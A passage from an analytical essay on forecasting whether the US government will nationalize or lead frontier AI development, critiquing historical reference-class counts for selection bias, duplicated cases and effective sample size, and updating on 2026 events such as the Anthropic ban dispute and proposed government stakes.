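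Hastings-Woodhouse mentions her three precedents in a single sentence and takes no position on how likely a centralized project is, so it would be unfair to treat them as a count of how often governments take control. Still, a reader could easily conclude that governments usually run technologies as important as AI. Two of the three clearly fit that conclusion, but telecommunications fits it less well, because private companies ran the American telephone network except during a year of government control in 1918–19.

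Grogan makes a stronger claim, that every dual-use technology that significantly changed state power has come under government authority in its national security uses. But Grogan's own account of cryptography ends with the technology spreading beyond the reach of regulators, and the civilian internet is mostly private, although the government runs separate classified networks. These cases fit the claim only if it means that the government controls its own secret uses of a technology, and almost any technology that an army uses would meet that standard.

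Governments can also have that kind of control while OpenAI and Anthropic remain privately owned. Grogan expects governments to rely on open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without a company's permission. If that works, governments have one less reason to nationalize an AI company.

Elsewhere in the paper, Grogan uses railroads and electric utilities to argue that companies that build infrastructure often don't capture its value. The paper includes neither among its precedents for state control, although the US government took over the railroads in 1917. That takeover would have supported the paper's argument about state control, so selective memory can evidently leave out helpful evidence as well as inconvenient evidence.

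Thierer's precedents have a different bias, because he chose them to show that government control works badly. One is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares until the economist Alfred Kahn helped abolish it. Another is communications, where he blames licensing and price controls for protecting monopolies. He contrasts these with the internet, where companies were free to experiment. GPS and the moon landings would have weakened his case, since the government ran both and they worked. The Civil Aeronautics Board never owned the airlines, so it is better evidence about regulation than about nationalization.

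Other writers compare AI to private industries. McGarry's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens it to the automobile, mass electrification and cellular devices. Someone who had read only McGarry would probably guess a much lower rate of state control than someone who had read only Hastings-Woodhouse.

None of the three texts in the table uses aircraft manufacture as a precedent. The government bought a large share of the aircraft companies' output and seized a North American Aviation plant in 1941, but the industry stayed mostly private. This mixed record doesn't show that governments always take control or that they should stay out, but it may be a better guide to AI than cases that support either claim.

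A researcher can estimate s/q by checking how many technologies on an independent list also appear in texts like these. For example, the state owned four of the twelve technologies coded earlier, and Grogan mentions two of them (nuclear fission and space launch). Grogan also mentions two of the eight private ones (the telephone and public-key cryptography), so s/q is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2. But if "telecommunications" also covers radio and communications satellites, Grogan mentions four of the eight private ones and the ratio falls to 1. A real estimate would need a longer list that wasn't compiled from memory.

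*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz describes the nuclear analogy as particularly common, but the review can't show how common it is compared with other analogies, because Hatz searched only for works on nuclear topics.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology can be useful even though the two are very different. Researchers borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, and learn from failures, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Because governments once seriously discussed such a plan, equally ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

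The nuclear case can show how spies got around the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, even if it isn't typical. But a single case can't show how often governments take over technologies. Hatz notes that some researchers acknowledge this problem, and that many contrast early state control of nuclear technology with the dominance of private companies in AI.

The word "nuclear" also covers several outcomes. Some of the works Hatz reviewed study the wartime bomb project, while others study the regulation of nuclear power for lessons about AI safety. A writer who cites nuclear technology as a precedent for AI could therefore mean a state monopoly or a regulated private firm.

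### Forgotten takeovers and missing inventions

Forgotten cases can also make state control look rarer than it was. Few people remember brief seizures, such as the government's roughly three-week control of the railroads during the Second World War. Ordinary contracts are also easy to forget, even when officials made most of the important decisions. Even recent cases are hard to track. Thierer writes that the Trump administration acquired shares or golden shares in a dozen companies within about a year, but names only U.S. Steel and Intel.

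Suppose that 8 of the 20 state-run technologies in the earlier example were famous government projects, and that the other 12 were quiet contracts or brief seizures. The researcher lists the famous ones with a probability of 0.8, the quiet ones with a probability of 0.2, and the 40 private technologies with a probability of 0.4 as before. The expected numbers are

- famous projects: 8 × 0.8 = 6.4
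- quiet cases: 12 × 0.2 = 2.4
- private technologies: 40 × 0.4 = 16.

The listed rate is 8.8 ÷ 24.8, or 35%, close to the true 33%. If only 4 of the 20 were famous, the listed rate would be 29%, which is too low. We can't tell whether the list overstates or understates the rate overall without knowing how many quiet cases there were.

Even when the errors cancel out, the list misrepresents how governments take control. Famous projects make up 40% of the state-run technologies in the first version of this example but 73% of those on the list. A forecaster who used the list would overestimate the chance of another Manhattan Project and underestimate the chance of a contract or short seizure.

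For nationalization in particular, I would expect salience to lower the rate.

Most of the best-known American cases, such as the atomic bomb and Apollo, are state-led development, while many American takeovers were short and are now obscure. The main exception is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which people remember because he lost in the Supreme Court. A list from memory could therefore overstate how often the government builds technologies and understate how often it takes them over. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that debates about selection bias can stall over disagreements about the dependent variable. Something similar could happen here if one person is thinking of state-led development and another of takeovers.

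The 2024 count also omits some technologies, and its author names two, CRISPR and the F-35. CRISPR would presumably score 0, because the government didn't control its invention. The F-35 would probably score 1, although nine countries took part in the project. Adding both raises the rate from 28% to 29% (8.7 ÷ 29.5). One reader also asked why the list included the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics. Both would score 0, and adding them too brings the rate back to 28%.

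This is only mildly reassuring, because people tend to notice missing cases when they are famous. Nobody pointed out that the count omitted synthetic rubber, for example. The author says that many important innovations are missing because time was limited, and that CRISPR and the F-35 are missing because of how Anderson-Samways collected the cases. These explanations don't suggest a deliberate bias toward or away from state control, but they don't rule out an accidental one.

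Lists of inventions also tend to leave out failed projects. A list of successful technologies would omit the nuclear-powered bomber, which the US government spent years trying to build before giving up in 1961, along with the many private projects that ran out of money. These omissions matter for AI because a government could take over a company whose technology later disappoints.

### A list made in advance

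The best remedy is a sampling frame, a full list from which the researcher draws cases. Its compilers should have made it for another purpose, so that their views about nationalization couldn't affect what they included. They should also have made it before anyone knew the outcomes, so that a technology couldn't get onto the list by becoming famous after a takeover. The researcher then codes every entry, including the unremarkable ones.

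*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* meets the first condition, because other people compiled its five source lists for their own purposes. It doesn't meet the second, because the lists, which date from 2005 to 2025, mostly cover technologies whose histories were already known. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also included past AI systems only if Epoch AI had judged them historically significant, which favors models that people remember.

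The Department of Defense's 1990 plan, which lists twenty critical technologies, comes closer to meeting both conditions. A researcher would exclude any that no private company was developing or operating in 1990, then count takeovers of the rest through 1999. An old export-control list would work the same way but might have hundreds of entries. Geddes recommends a random sample when there are too many cases to study. The researcher could have a computer choose 60 entries at random, so that no one could replace an obscure technology with a famous one.

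Some entries, such as "advanced materials", will be hard to code because they could cover dozens of industries. The researcher should write a rule for splitting such entries before looking up what happened to them, and should report any that still can't be coded. Silently dropping them could again bias the sample toward state control, because the entries with the best-documented histories may well be those in which the government was most involved.

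Even a good sampling frame would miss some technologies. Officials in 1990 couldn't list technologies that nobody had thought of yet, and a public list might leave out secret programs. Defense officials also chose technologies that already interested them, so the resulting rate would apply only to technologies that attract the same kind of attention, as AI does.

With only twenty cases, the true rate could also be as high as 14% even if the government took over none of them, using the same 95% limit as before. And most known US takeovers happened during a world war, but the United States fought no world war in the 1990s.

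For wartime, a researcher could use an older list, such as the industries in the 1914 US Census of Manufactures, and check what the government had done with each by 1923. Census officials had no reason to care which industries the government would later seize. But this list would miss the most important American takeovers of the First World War, those of the railroads, telephones and commercial radio stations, because these were not manufacturing industries. The researcher would need to add lists of transport and communications companies from the same years, and choose those lists before counting how many of the companies the government took over.

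## How many separate cases does the list contain?

Even a list made in advance can contain the same evidence more than once. A researcher might file one technology in several classes, so that the atomic bomb raises the rate for both ambitious technologies and megaprojects. A single crisis might determine what happens to several technologies, as the First World War did for American railroads, telephones and radio. Or the researcher might split one technology into many entries and score each one. All of these make the rate less certain than the number of entries suggests, and some also change the rate.

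### One technology in several classes

If every score is a whole number, the 35 innovations in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* account for at least 42 entries, so at least seven entries are repeats. The steam engine and nanotechnology also each appeared on two source lists before the researchers removed them.

There may be fewer than seven repeats. The ambitious technologies come from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that mentions 11 examples. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed seven ambitious technologies as not purely American. If they started with those 11, four were left, and the class's 63% would require a fractional score, such as 2.5 out of 4. With the other classes unchanged, the list would have 38 entries and three repeats.

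An overall rate should count each innovation once. Of the list's 42 entries, 21 (50%) are state-led, but seven entries are repeats, which leaves 35 separate innovations. The government led 14 of these (40%) if all seven repeats are state-led, and 21 (60%) if all seven are private. The true rate may be closer to 40%, because huge government projects like the atomic bomb tend to fit several classes.

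Averaging the class rates still counts a shared case more than once. If the atomic bomb is in the ambitious, dual-use and megaproject classes, removing it lowers their rates to 57% (4/7), 50% (3/6) and 75% (6/8), and lowers the average of all five classes from 52% to 49%. Coefficient Giving's report reasonably argues that many weak arguments, each from a different reference class, can together narrow down an estimate, but three classes that all contain the atomic bomb provide fewer than three separate arguments.

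### Splitting and lumping

One reader of *Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, the 2024 count, complained that the list seemed arbitrary because its entries differ enormously in size. "Nanotechnology" is one entry, and so is a single line of experiments on redesigning a virus's proteins so that it can infect new hosts. The author shared the concern but still considered the list reasonably meaningful. The author replied that narrow entries often correspond to an early breakthrough and broad ones to a set of related breakthroughs and their deployment, so the case for mixing stages of invention applies here too.

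This explains why a list might include both kinds of entry, but not why they should have equal weight. If nanotechnology were split as finely as virus research, it could fill most of the list. The 2024 count also has separate entries for the first synthetic poliovirus (scored 1) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (scored 0), although both came from assembling genetic material in a laboratory. Treating them as one technology with a score of 0.5 would lower the result from 28% to 27% (7.2 out of 26.5). The change is small because only two entries are merged, but a field with ten narrow entries could affect the percentage much more.

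The class of past AI developments is such a field. It has about 13 entries, three of them state-led. Merging them into one entry with a score of 3/13 would raise the rate over all the classes from 21/42 (50%) to 18.2/30 (61%). One reason to leave them separate is that different organizations built the models and the government could have led any of them. But many of these organizations worked under similar conditions, so the 13 models probably aren't 13 separate tests of what the government does about AI.

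Nuclear technology shows the opposite effect. Of the twelve technologies coded earlier, only nuclear fission and space launch were state monopolies. The table shows what happens if the researcher replaces nuclear fission with separate entries for weapons, enrichment and power reactors.

| How nuclear technology is entered | Codes for 1946 | Codes for 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 2/12 (17%) | 2/12 (17%) if coded for weapons, 1/12 (8%) if coded for reactors |
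| Three cases | 4/14 (29%) | 3/14 (21%) |

Listing reactors, enrichment and weapons as three entries instead of one adds almost no information for 1946, because Congress reserved all three for the government in a single act. By 1964 Congress had opened reactors to private owners, while the government still ran every enrichment plant and made all the weapons. Separate entries make more sense by then, because the government could treat the three activities differently.

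Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics and accept that some marginal cases will remain uncertain. Their definition may help a researcher decide whether the computer and the integrated circuit are one technology. For a forecast about governments, though, it seems better to count technologies separately when a government could make a separate decision about each. If one law or order determined what happened to several entries, they should usually be one case. The researcher should apply this rule regardless of the nationalization rate it produces, since splitting government projects raises the rate and splitting private industries lowers it.

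Splitting cases can also make takeovers look rarer. With no takeovers in 14 cases, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/16, or 6.3%. Splitting each case into three adds no new evidence, but there are now no takeovers in 42 cases, and the estimate falls to 1/44, or 2.3%.

The same problem arises in Coefficient Giving's report on when AGI will arrive. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within ten years is 91% if each year counts as one attempt and 99% if each month does. The report solves this by choosing a starting probability for a fixed period, such as 20 years, and lowering the chance per attempt when attempts are shorter. The same solution works for takeovers. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance that the government takes over a given technology. If the forecaster keeps that 50% for the whole technology and spreads it over the three parts, the estimate for a whole technology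 stays at 6.3% after the split.

### One crisis, several technologies

The atomic bomb, radar, the electronic computer and penicillin are different technologies, but the Second World War shaped what the US government did with all of them. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in 1941, paid for work on radar, penicillin and, at first, the bomb. The Army paid for ENIAC under a separate contract. Without the war, the government would probably have spent far less on all four.

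But the four had different outcomes. The government ran the bomb project, while private companies manufactured most of the penicillin. A common cause makes a list less informative only to the extent that it makes the outcomes more alike. If the war had not changed how many technologies the government controlled, the four would be as informative as any others.

Cases can also influence one another directly. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of about 350 societies, which showed that certain marriage customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently, a question social scientists still call Galton's problem. If most had copied their neighbors, a combination found in thirty societies might have arisen only once.

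Governments copy each other too. If many countries with state-owned telephones were following Britain's example, twenty such countries count as fewer than twenty independent tests of whether governments take over new technologies. Imitation can also happen within one country. The US government already controlled radio and the railroads when President Wilson took over the telephones in July 1918, which probably made that takeover easier to imagine and to defend.

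### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent cases at hand. If n cases fall into clusters of m cases each, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster, then

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

When cases are independent, their random errors partly cancel out in the average. They cancel less when outcomes within a cluster are correlated. If each cluster has m cases and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent cases. The clusters make no difference if r is 0, but if r is 1, all the cases in a cluster have the same outcome, so the cluster provides only as much information as one case.

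Suppose the 35 innovations in the IAPS study form seven clusters of five, and r is 0.3. The effective sample size is

35 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16.

On the same assumptions, the 27.5 cases in the 2024 count are equivalent to 12.5 separate cases, and the 95% interval for its rate widens from 15–47% to 11–56%.

Real clusters vary in size, and one large cluster reduces the effective sample size more than several small ones. Suppose 15 of the 35 innovations came from the same war and the other 20 were unrelated to any other case. Then m should be the size of each case's cluster, averaged over the 35 cases, which is (15 × 15 + 20 × 1) ÷ 35, or 7. With r at 0.3, the effective sample size is again 12.5, even though most of the cases are independent.

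The right value of r is hard to know. One way to guess it is to suppose that the government controlled one technology in a cluster, then estimate the chance that it also controlled another. That chance equals p + r(1 − p), where p is the overall rate of government control. The table uses the 2024 count's rate of 28% for p and assumes clusters of five technologies.

| r | Chance of control, given control of another case in the cluster | What 35 cases are worth |
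|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 16 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 7 |

Someone who knew that the US government had controlled the atomic bomb might reasonably put the chance that it controlled another wartime technology at anywhere from 35% to 70%. The 35 cases would then count as between 10 and 25 separate cases.

The published data don't narrow down the correlation, r, very much. If we treat the wartime and peacetime technologies in the 2024 count as two clusters, the 15-point gap between their rates is compatible with an r of 0. But a gap of 15 points or less would also occur about three times in ten if r were 0.3. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if officials who were busy running one project left the next one to private companies.

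Takeovers are probably more closely correlated with one another than cases of state-led development are. The government took over the radio, railroad and telephone industries within about sixteen months of each other, so a value of r that suits the 2024 count may be too low for a forecast of nationalization.

### Removing one cluster at a time

A researcher can find out how much a cluster affects the rate without guessing r. They can recalculate the rate with the whole cluster counted as one case, scored at its average, or with the cluster removed.

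This can be done only in part for the wartime cluster, because the text of the 2024 count gives only five scores. The computer scores 0.33, and the bomb should score 1. The table shows results for different possible scores for radar and penicillin, assuming that both are also on the list.

| Scores for radar and penicillin | Original rate | Cluster counted as one case | Cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|
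| Both 0 | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| One 0, one 1 | 28% | 24% | 23% |
| Both 1 | 28% | 21% | 19% |

Penicillin may not be on the list, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed antibiotics as not purely American. If it is there, it probably scores 0. If neither radar nor penicillin is on the list, removing the bomb and the computer gives 6.37 out of 25.5, or 25%, so the 28% doesn't seem to depend much on these four technologies. It depends more on the world wars and the Cold War as a whole, since the peacetime technologies alone give 19%.

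The author suggests that the peak in government control around 1945 might be an outlier. Removing only that peak would be a mistake, because removing the highest part of any list lowers the rate. The researcher should remove each cluster in turn, including those with little government control, and report the full range of results.

The same check works with the classes in the IAPS study. With the smallest counts, the rate over all entries is 50%. Removing the megaprojects lowers it to 42%, and removing past AI developments raises it to 62%. Removing any other class leaves it between 47% and 51%.

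The rate of takeovers is much less stable. With the telephone and radio included, the US government took over three of nine whole industries, or 33%. Seven of the nine existed in 1917 (all except the computer and the internet), and all three takeovers happened during the war. Without those seven, the rate is 0 out of 2, which is hardly any evidence.

The automobile belongs in the wartime cluster with the railroads, telephones and radio, because the government faced the same war when it left car companies in private hands. Removing only the other three would leave 0 takeovers in the remaining 6 cases, which makes takeovers look rarer than they were.

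The membership rule requires testing each technology every ten years. This would add many entries to the list, with the telephone alone appearing about fifteen times, but they would still cover the same world wars. Entries for the same decade would also share presidents, courts and wars, so the researcher should repeat the check by removing one decade at a time as well as one technology at a time.

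### Whether the two studies are separate evidence

The two studies share much of their evidence. Anderson-Samways worked on the cases for both, and Delaney, his co-author on *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, gave feedback on drafts of the 2024 count.

The 2024 count and the IAPS study also seem to draw their three shared classes from the same source lists. The 2024 count cites a book by Lipsey and his colleagues for its definition of general-purpose technologies, and the IAPS study takes its list from the same book. The 2024 count describes ambitious technologies in nearly the same words as Davidson. Its definition of dual-use technologies, which mentions "civilian (peaceful) and military (hostile) applications", matches the abstract of the article by Williams-Jones and colleagues, the source of the IAPS study's dual-use class.

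The entries also match, though not completely. The automobile, nanotechnology, the Standard Model of particle physics, the human genome and the redesign of virus proteins are all in the 2024 count and among the entries that Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed from their source lists. CRISPR was on one of those source lists but is missing from the 2024 count.

The two studies are therefore closer to two ways of coding one list than to two separate counts. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, together they would be worth about 1.1 independent studies under the formula for effective sample size. Adding foreign inventions back to the IAPS study's classes produced a rate close to 28%. This mainly supports the explanation for why the two studies differ, and shouldn't make anyone more confident that 28% is right.

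Most of the new evidence in the IAPS study comes from the megaprojects and past AI developments. By the lowest counts, the government led 10 of these 22 entries, or 45%. But some of the 22 may not be new, because the earlier data could also have included megaprojects like the atomic bomb.

The workshop's 34% forecast isn't fully independent of the historical counts either. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the reference-class data. Those who named particular classes mentioned megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious technologies once, and the atomic bomb could belong to all three. Averaging the workshop's forecast with the historical rates would therefore count some evidence twice, though probably not much, because the participants' initial forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

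## How should the historical rate be applied to AI?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the best-documented attempt to apply historical rates to AI, a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The five historical classes averaged 52%, so the participants must have thought AI was less likely than earlier technologies to end up in a government project.

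### What the workshop did with the base rates

The participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons independently. Then they saw one another's forecasts, the rates for the five classes and the tool that combines them. After a discussion, they gave their final forecasts.

Although the historical data led eight of the eleven to raise their estimates, the first forecasts still accounted for about 90% of the variation in the final ones (an R² of 0.9). Anderson-Samways and Delaney took this as a sign that the workshop hadn't changed people's minds much, but R² can't show that by itself. Suppose each participant moves a fraction w of the way from their own forecast to the base rate:

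final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × base rate.

If participants give a base rate of 52% a weight (w) of 0.25, first forecasts of 10% and 60% become 20.5% and 58%. If everyone uses the same w, the R² between first and final forecasts is exactly 1, whether w is 5% or 95%. An R² of 0.9 therefore shows only that the participants mostly kept their places relative to one another. The small average updates and the disagreement that remained at the end are better evidence that the base rates had little influence.

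Workshop participants saw the historical data and other people's forecasts at the same stage, so the effects of the two can't be separated. They also made their first forecasts before seeing the data, whereas Kahneman recommends starting with the base rate. People tend to stay close to the first number they write down. A future workshop could show the data to half the participants before they make any forecast, and compare the two groups.

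The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project. The average for the historical classes was 77%, but the researchers hadn't calculated it in time to show anyone. The forecast was 31 points below the historical average on this question, compared with 18 points below on the main question, where participants knew the average. This rough comparison may mean that seeing the data moved their forecasts toward the base rate, although the questions differ in other ways too.

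The participants' reasons for staying below the base rate were mostly about AI itself. Four expected the government to support private companies instead of leading, and four thought the AI system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project. These are sensible reasons to adjust a base rate, but nobody gave a number for each reason, so we can't tell whether the government's slowness lowered forecasts by 5 percentage points or 25.

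The 4% forecast for nationalization midway through development includes cases as limited as moving the unfinished model to a government laboratory while the company keeps everything else. One participant thought a sudden disaster might lead to such a nationalization, while three thought the political climate was unfavorable. The forecast for legal compulsion was only 3%, but five participants thought it would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

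All of these figures are conditional on the system appearing in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that is 60%, the chance of a successful government-led project is 20% (0.6 × 0.34), and the chance of nationalization midway is 2.4%.

### AI in December 2026

The US government has become much more involved with AI companies since the workshop's 2025 report. The four questions about ownership, development, production and use help show whether it has gained any control over them.

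Private investors still own the leading developers. In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might buy shares in them. A month later, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI might hand over 5% of the company. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Half of the shares is not quite a majority, so even this bill might not count as nationalization under the question about OpenAI and Anthropic, which requires a majority of the votes.

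These ideas are less far-fetched than they would have been a few years ago. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies since January 2025, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. President Trump has reportedly also considered a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. In a television interview on 23 November, he said he would have "loved" one but was worried about legal problems. A coder should still answer "private" for ownership, because a possible purchase doesn't change who owns the company.

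Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to let the Department of War use its products for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department wanted permission for any lawful use, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. But in March 2026 the department banned Anthropic's products from its systems and from its contractors' military work, which is nearly the opposite of taking the company over.

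The courts have disagreed about the ban. In August a federal court in California rejected a designation under one law, because that law covers sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its terms in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under another law, two to one. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

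Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's managers still choose what the company builds. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't change this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. Because the companies hire the auditors and the committees are part of their own boards, officials gain information and some influence but no vote on what the companies do.

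In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The group is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It doesn't build AI. It may let the companies set up their own body to write safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, and they could change some of the answers below.

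| Question | Answer in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the companies? | Private owners | Government stakes or a tax paid in shares |
| Who decides on development? | Private companies | Defense Production Act orders or federal approval of training |
| Who may produce AI? | Anyone | A federal charter or license for developers |
| Who may use it? | Anyone, apart from the June export order | Wider export controls |

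The last answer is debatable because the June order restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. In the demonstration set of twelve technologies, computers were coded "anyone" even though some were under export controls. If a coder treats AI the same way, AI gets no label, like the computer and the integrated circuit. If the order counts as a permit, Anthropic is a regulated private firm. Either way, the companies haven't been taken over but still could be.

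Two proposals in Congress would change the answer about production. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require every AI company to obtain a federal charter, with Congress itself deciding on companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Despite their charters, these companies would be regulated private firms rather than chartered corporations like COMSAT, because Congress wouldn't create them and the government wouldn't necessarily choose the safety specialist, union representative and public-interest advocate who would sit on their boards. Jayapal has published a framework but hasn't introduced a bill.

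Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September. It would ban superintelligence and require government authorization to develop other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A new federal department could order companies to modify or disable dangerous systems, so the government would also share decisions about development. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill remains in committee and that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

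### From a share to a dated probability

A historical share has no deadline, but a forecast needs one. If 10% of technologies had a takeover within 20 years and the risk was the same every year, the yearly risk was about 0.5%, and the risk over four years was about 2%. In general, if a share p had the outcome within T years, the chance within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

For the nine years from 2027 to 2035, the same 10% becomes 4.6%.

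Technologies have had very different amounts of time in which a takeover could happen, so it is better to count the years directly. Take the seven general-purpose technologies in the rebuilt takeover count. They began at roughly these dates: the steamship in 1807, the railway in 1830, electricity in 1882, the automobile in 1896, the airplane in 1909, the computer in 1951 and the internet in 1995. If each technology's years run until its first takeover, or until 2026 if it had none, then

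- for whole industries, there was one takeover in 803 years, or 0.12% a year
- for any company or its property, there were four in 546 years, or 0.73% a year.

Over nine years, these come to 1.1% and 6.4%. The corresponding shares were 14% and 57%, so using them to forecast 2027–2035 would overstate the risk about ninefold or more. The 6.4% is the chance that the government takes over at least one company in the industry, so the chance for OpenAI or Anthropic in particular should be lower, unless the government would take over the leading companies first.

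The assumption of constant risk is clearly wrong, because most of these takeovers happened during a world war or preparations for one. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% in ordinary times and 10% in a major war, and that there is a 10% chance of a three-year war between 2027 and 2035. The chance of a takeover is then

0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 28% = 4.4%.

Nearly two-thirds of this estimate comes from the 10% chance of war. A forecaster who uses numbers like these should probably spend more time estimating the chance of war than refining the list of technologies.

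The risk has also changed for minority stakes. Earlier administrations usually bought shares during wars or crises and with lawmakers' approval, according to CBS News, while most of the recent stakes came without either. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals by October 2026, including warrants, or about two a month. A yearly rate from the whole twentieth century would be far too low for minority stakes. But a stake of a few percent isn't a takeover, so the recent rate can't replace the 0.73%.

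The same formula shouldn't be applied to the 28% or 59% estimates of state-led development, because those are shares of inventions, and each invention is finished only once. Each share should instead be multiplied by the chance that the AI system appears before the deadline, as was done with the workshop's 34%.

### Updating on the events of 2026

New evidence can move a forecast away from the base rate by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. Suppose that 60% of technologies that governments later took over had first caused an open dispute between the developer and the armed forces, but only 20% of the others had. The ratio is 3. A prior chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and

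1/9 × 3 = 3/9,

which is odds of 1 to 3, or a chance of 25%.

Nobody has collected the data needed to calculate the ratio for a dispute like Anthropic's. The government did seize Smith & Wesson and a few other companies that refused its terms during the First World War, which suggests a ratio above 1. But the Department of War's response suggests it thinks it can manage without Anthropic's models, which would give it less need to own the company. A ratio of about 1.5 therefore seems more reasonable than 3. Starting from 6%, that gives odds of 9 to 94, or a probability of about 9%.

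If the full court strikes down the ban, officials who want a model without restrictions will lose one of their milder options. They might then accept Anthropic's terms, or they might again threaten to use the Defense Production Act.

Related evidence is easy to count more than once. For example, four pieces of news all reflect the same increase in political support for public ownership: the talk of government stakes in AI companies, Sanders's share tax, the 41 federal stakes and the reported interest in Nvidia. If together they deserve a ratio of 2, they raise a 6% forecast to only 11%. Assigning a ratio of 2 to each and multiplying would give 16 and raise the forecast to 51%.

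Even that may be too much. Thierer argues in an R Street Institute article that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for political control or government ownership. If he is right, such calls are nearly as common for technologies that governments leave alone as for those they take over. If calls occurred in 90% of takeovers and 80% of other cases, the ratio would be only about 1.1, which would raise 6% to 7%.

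Some of the year's news should lower the forecast. A government that planned to take over AI companies soon would have little reason to let them hire their own auditors or write their own standards, so the accord probably has a ratio below 1. The forecaster also shouldn't update on the facts that put AI in the reference class. If every technology in the class has military uses, the military uses of AI are no reason to forecast a rate above the class's.

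### Whether AI's own history belongs in the class

The choice of classes can affect the estimate of state-led development as much as all of this news. A simple weighted average of the five class rates shows how much the estimate changes with the weights.

| Weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| All five classes equal | 52% |
| Past AI counts as much as the other four together | 41% |
| Past AI left out | 60% |
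| Megaprojects left out | 46% |
| General-purpose technologies and past AI only | 32% |
| Dual-use technologies and megaprojects only | 68% |

Someone who already expects a government project can find a reason to prefer the last row, and a skeptic can find one to prefer the row above it. To prevent this, a forecaster should choose the weights before seeing the rates. The workshop's participants had no chance to do so.

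Past AI is the hardest class to weight. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that the private development of past models could make private development more likely in future. Private companies already have the researchers, data centers and customers, so a government that wanted to lead would have to attract or replace them. This is a cause of private development that the other four classes don't capture.

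Most past AI models were built when few officials had reason to care about them. In 1938, a forecaster who looked only at the history of nuclear physics would have found university laboratories and very little government control. In 1946, Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly. How governments treat a field before it becomes strategic may be a poor guide to how they treat it afterwards.

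Using past AI models to estimate the takeover rate comes close to assuming the answer. A company is at risk of takeover because it develops the technology privately, so private development can't also be evidence that the company is safe. At least ten of the past AI entries were private, and the government took over none of them. Adding ten such entries to the seven general-purpose technologies would lower the whole-industry rate from 1/7 (14%) to 1/17 (6%), mainly because the government didn't take over models that few people outside the field had heard of.

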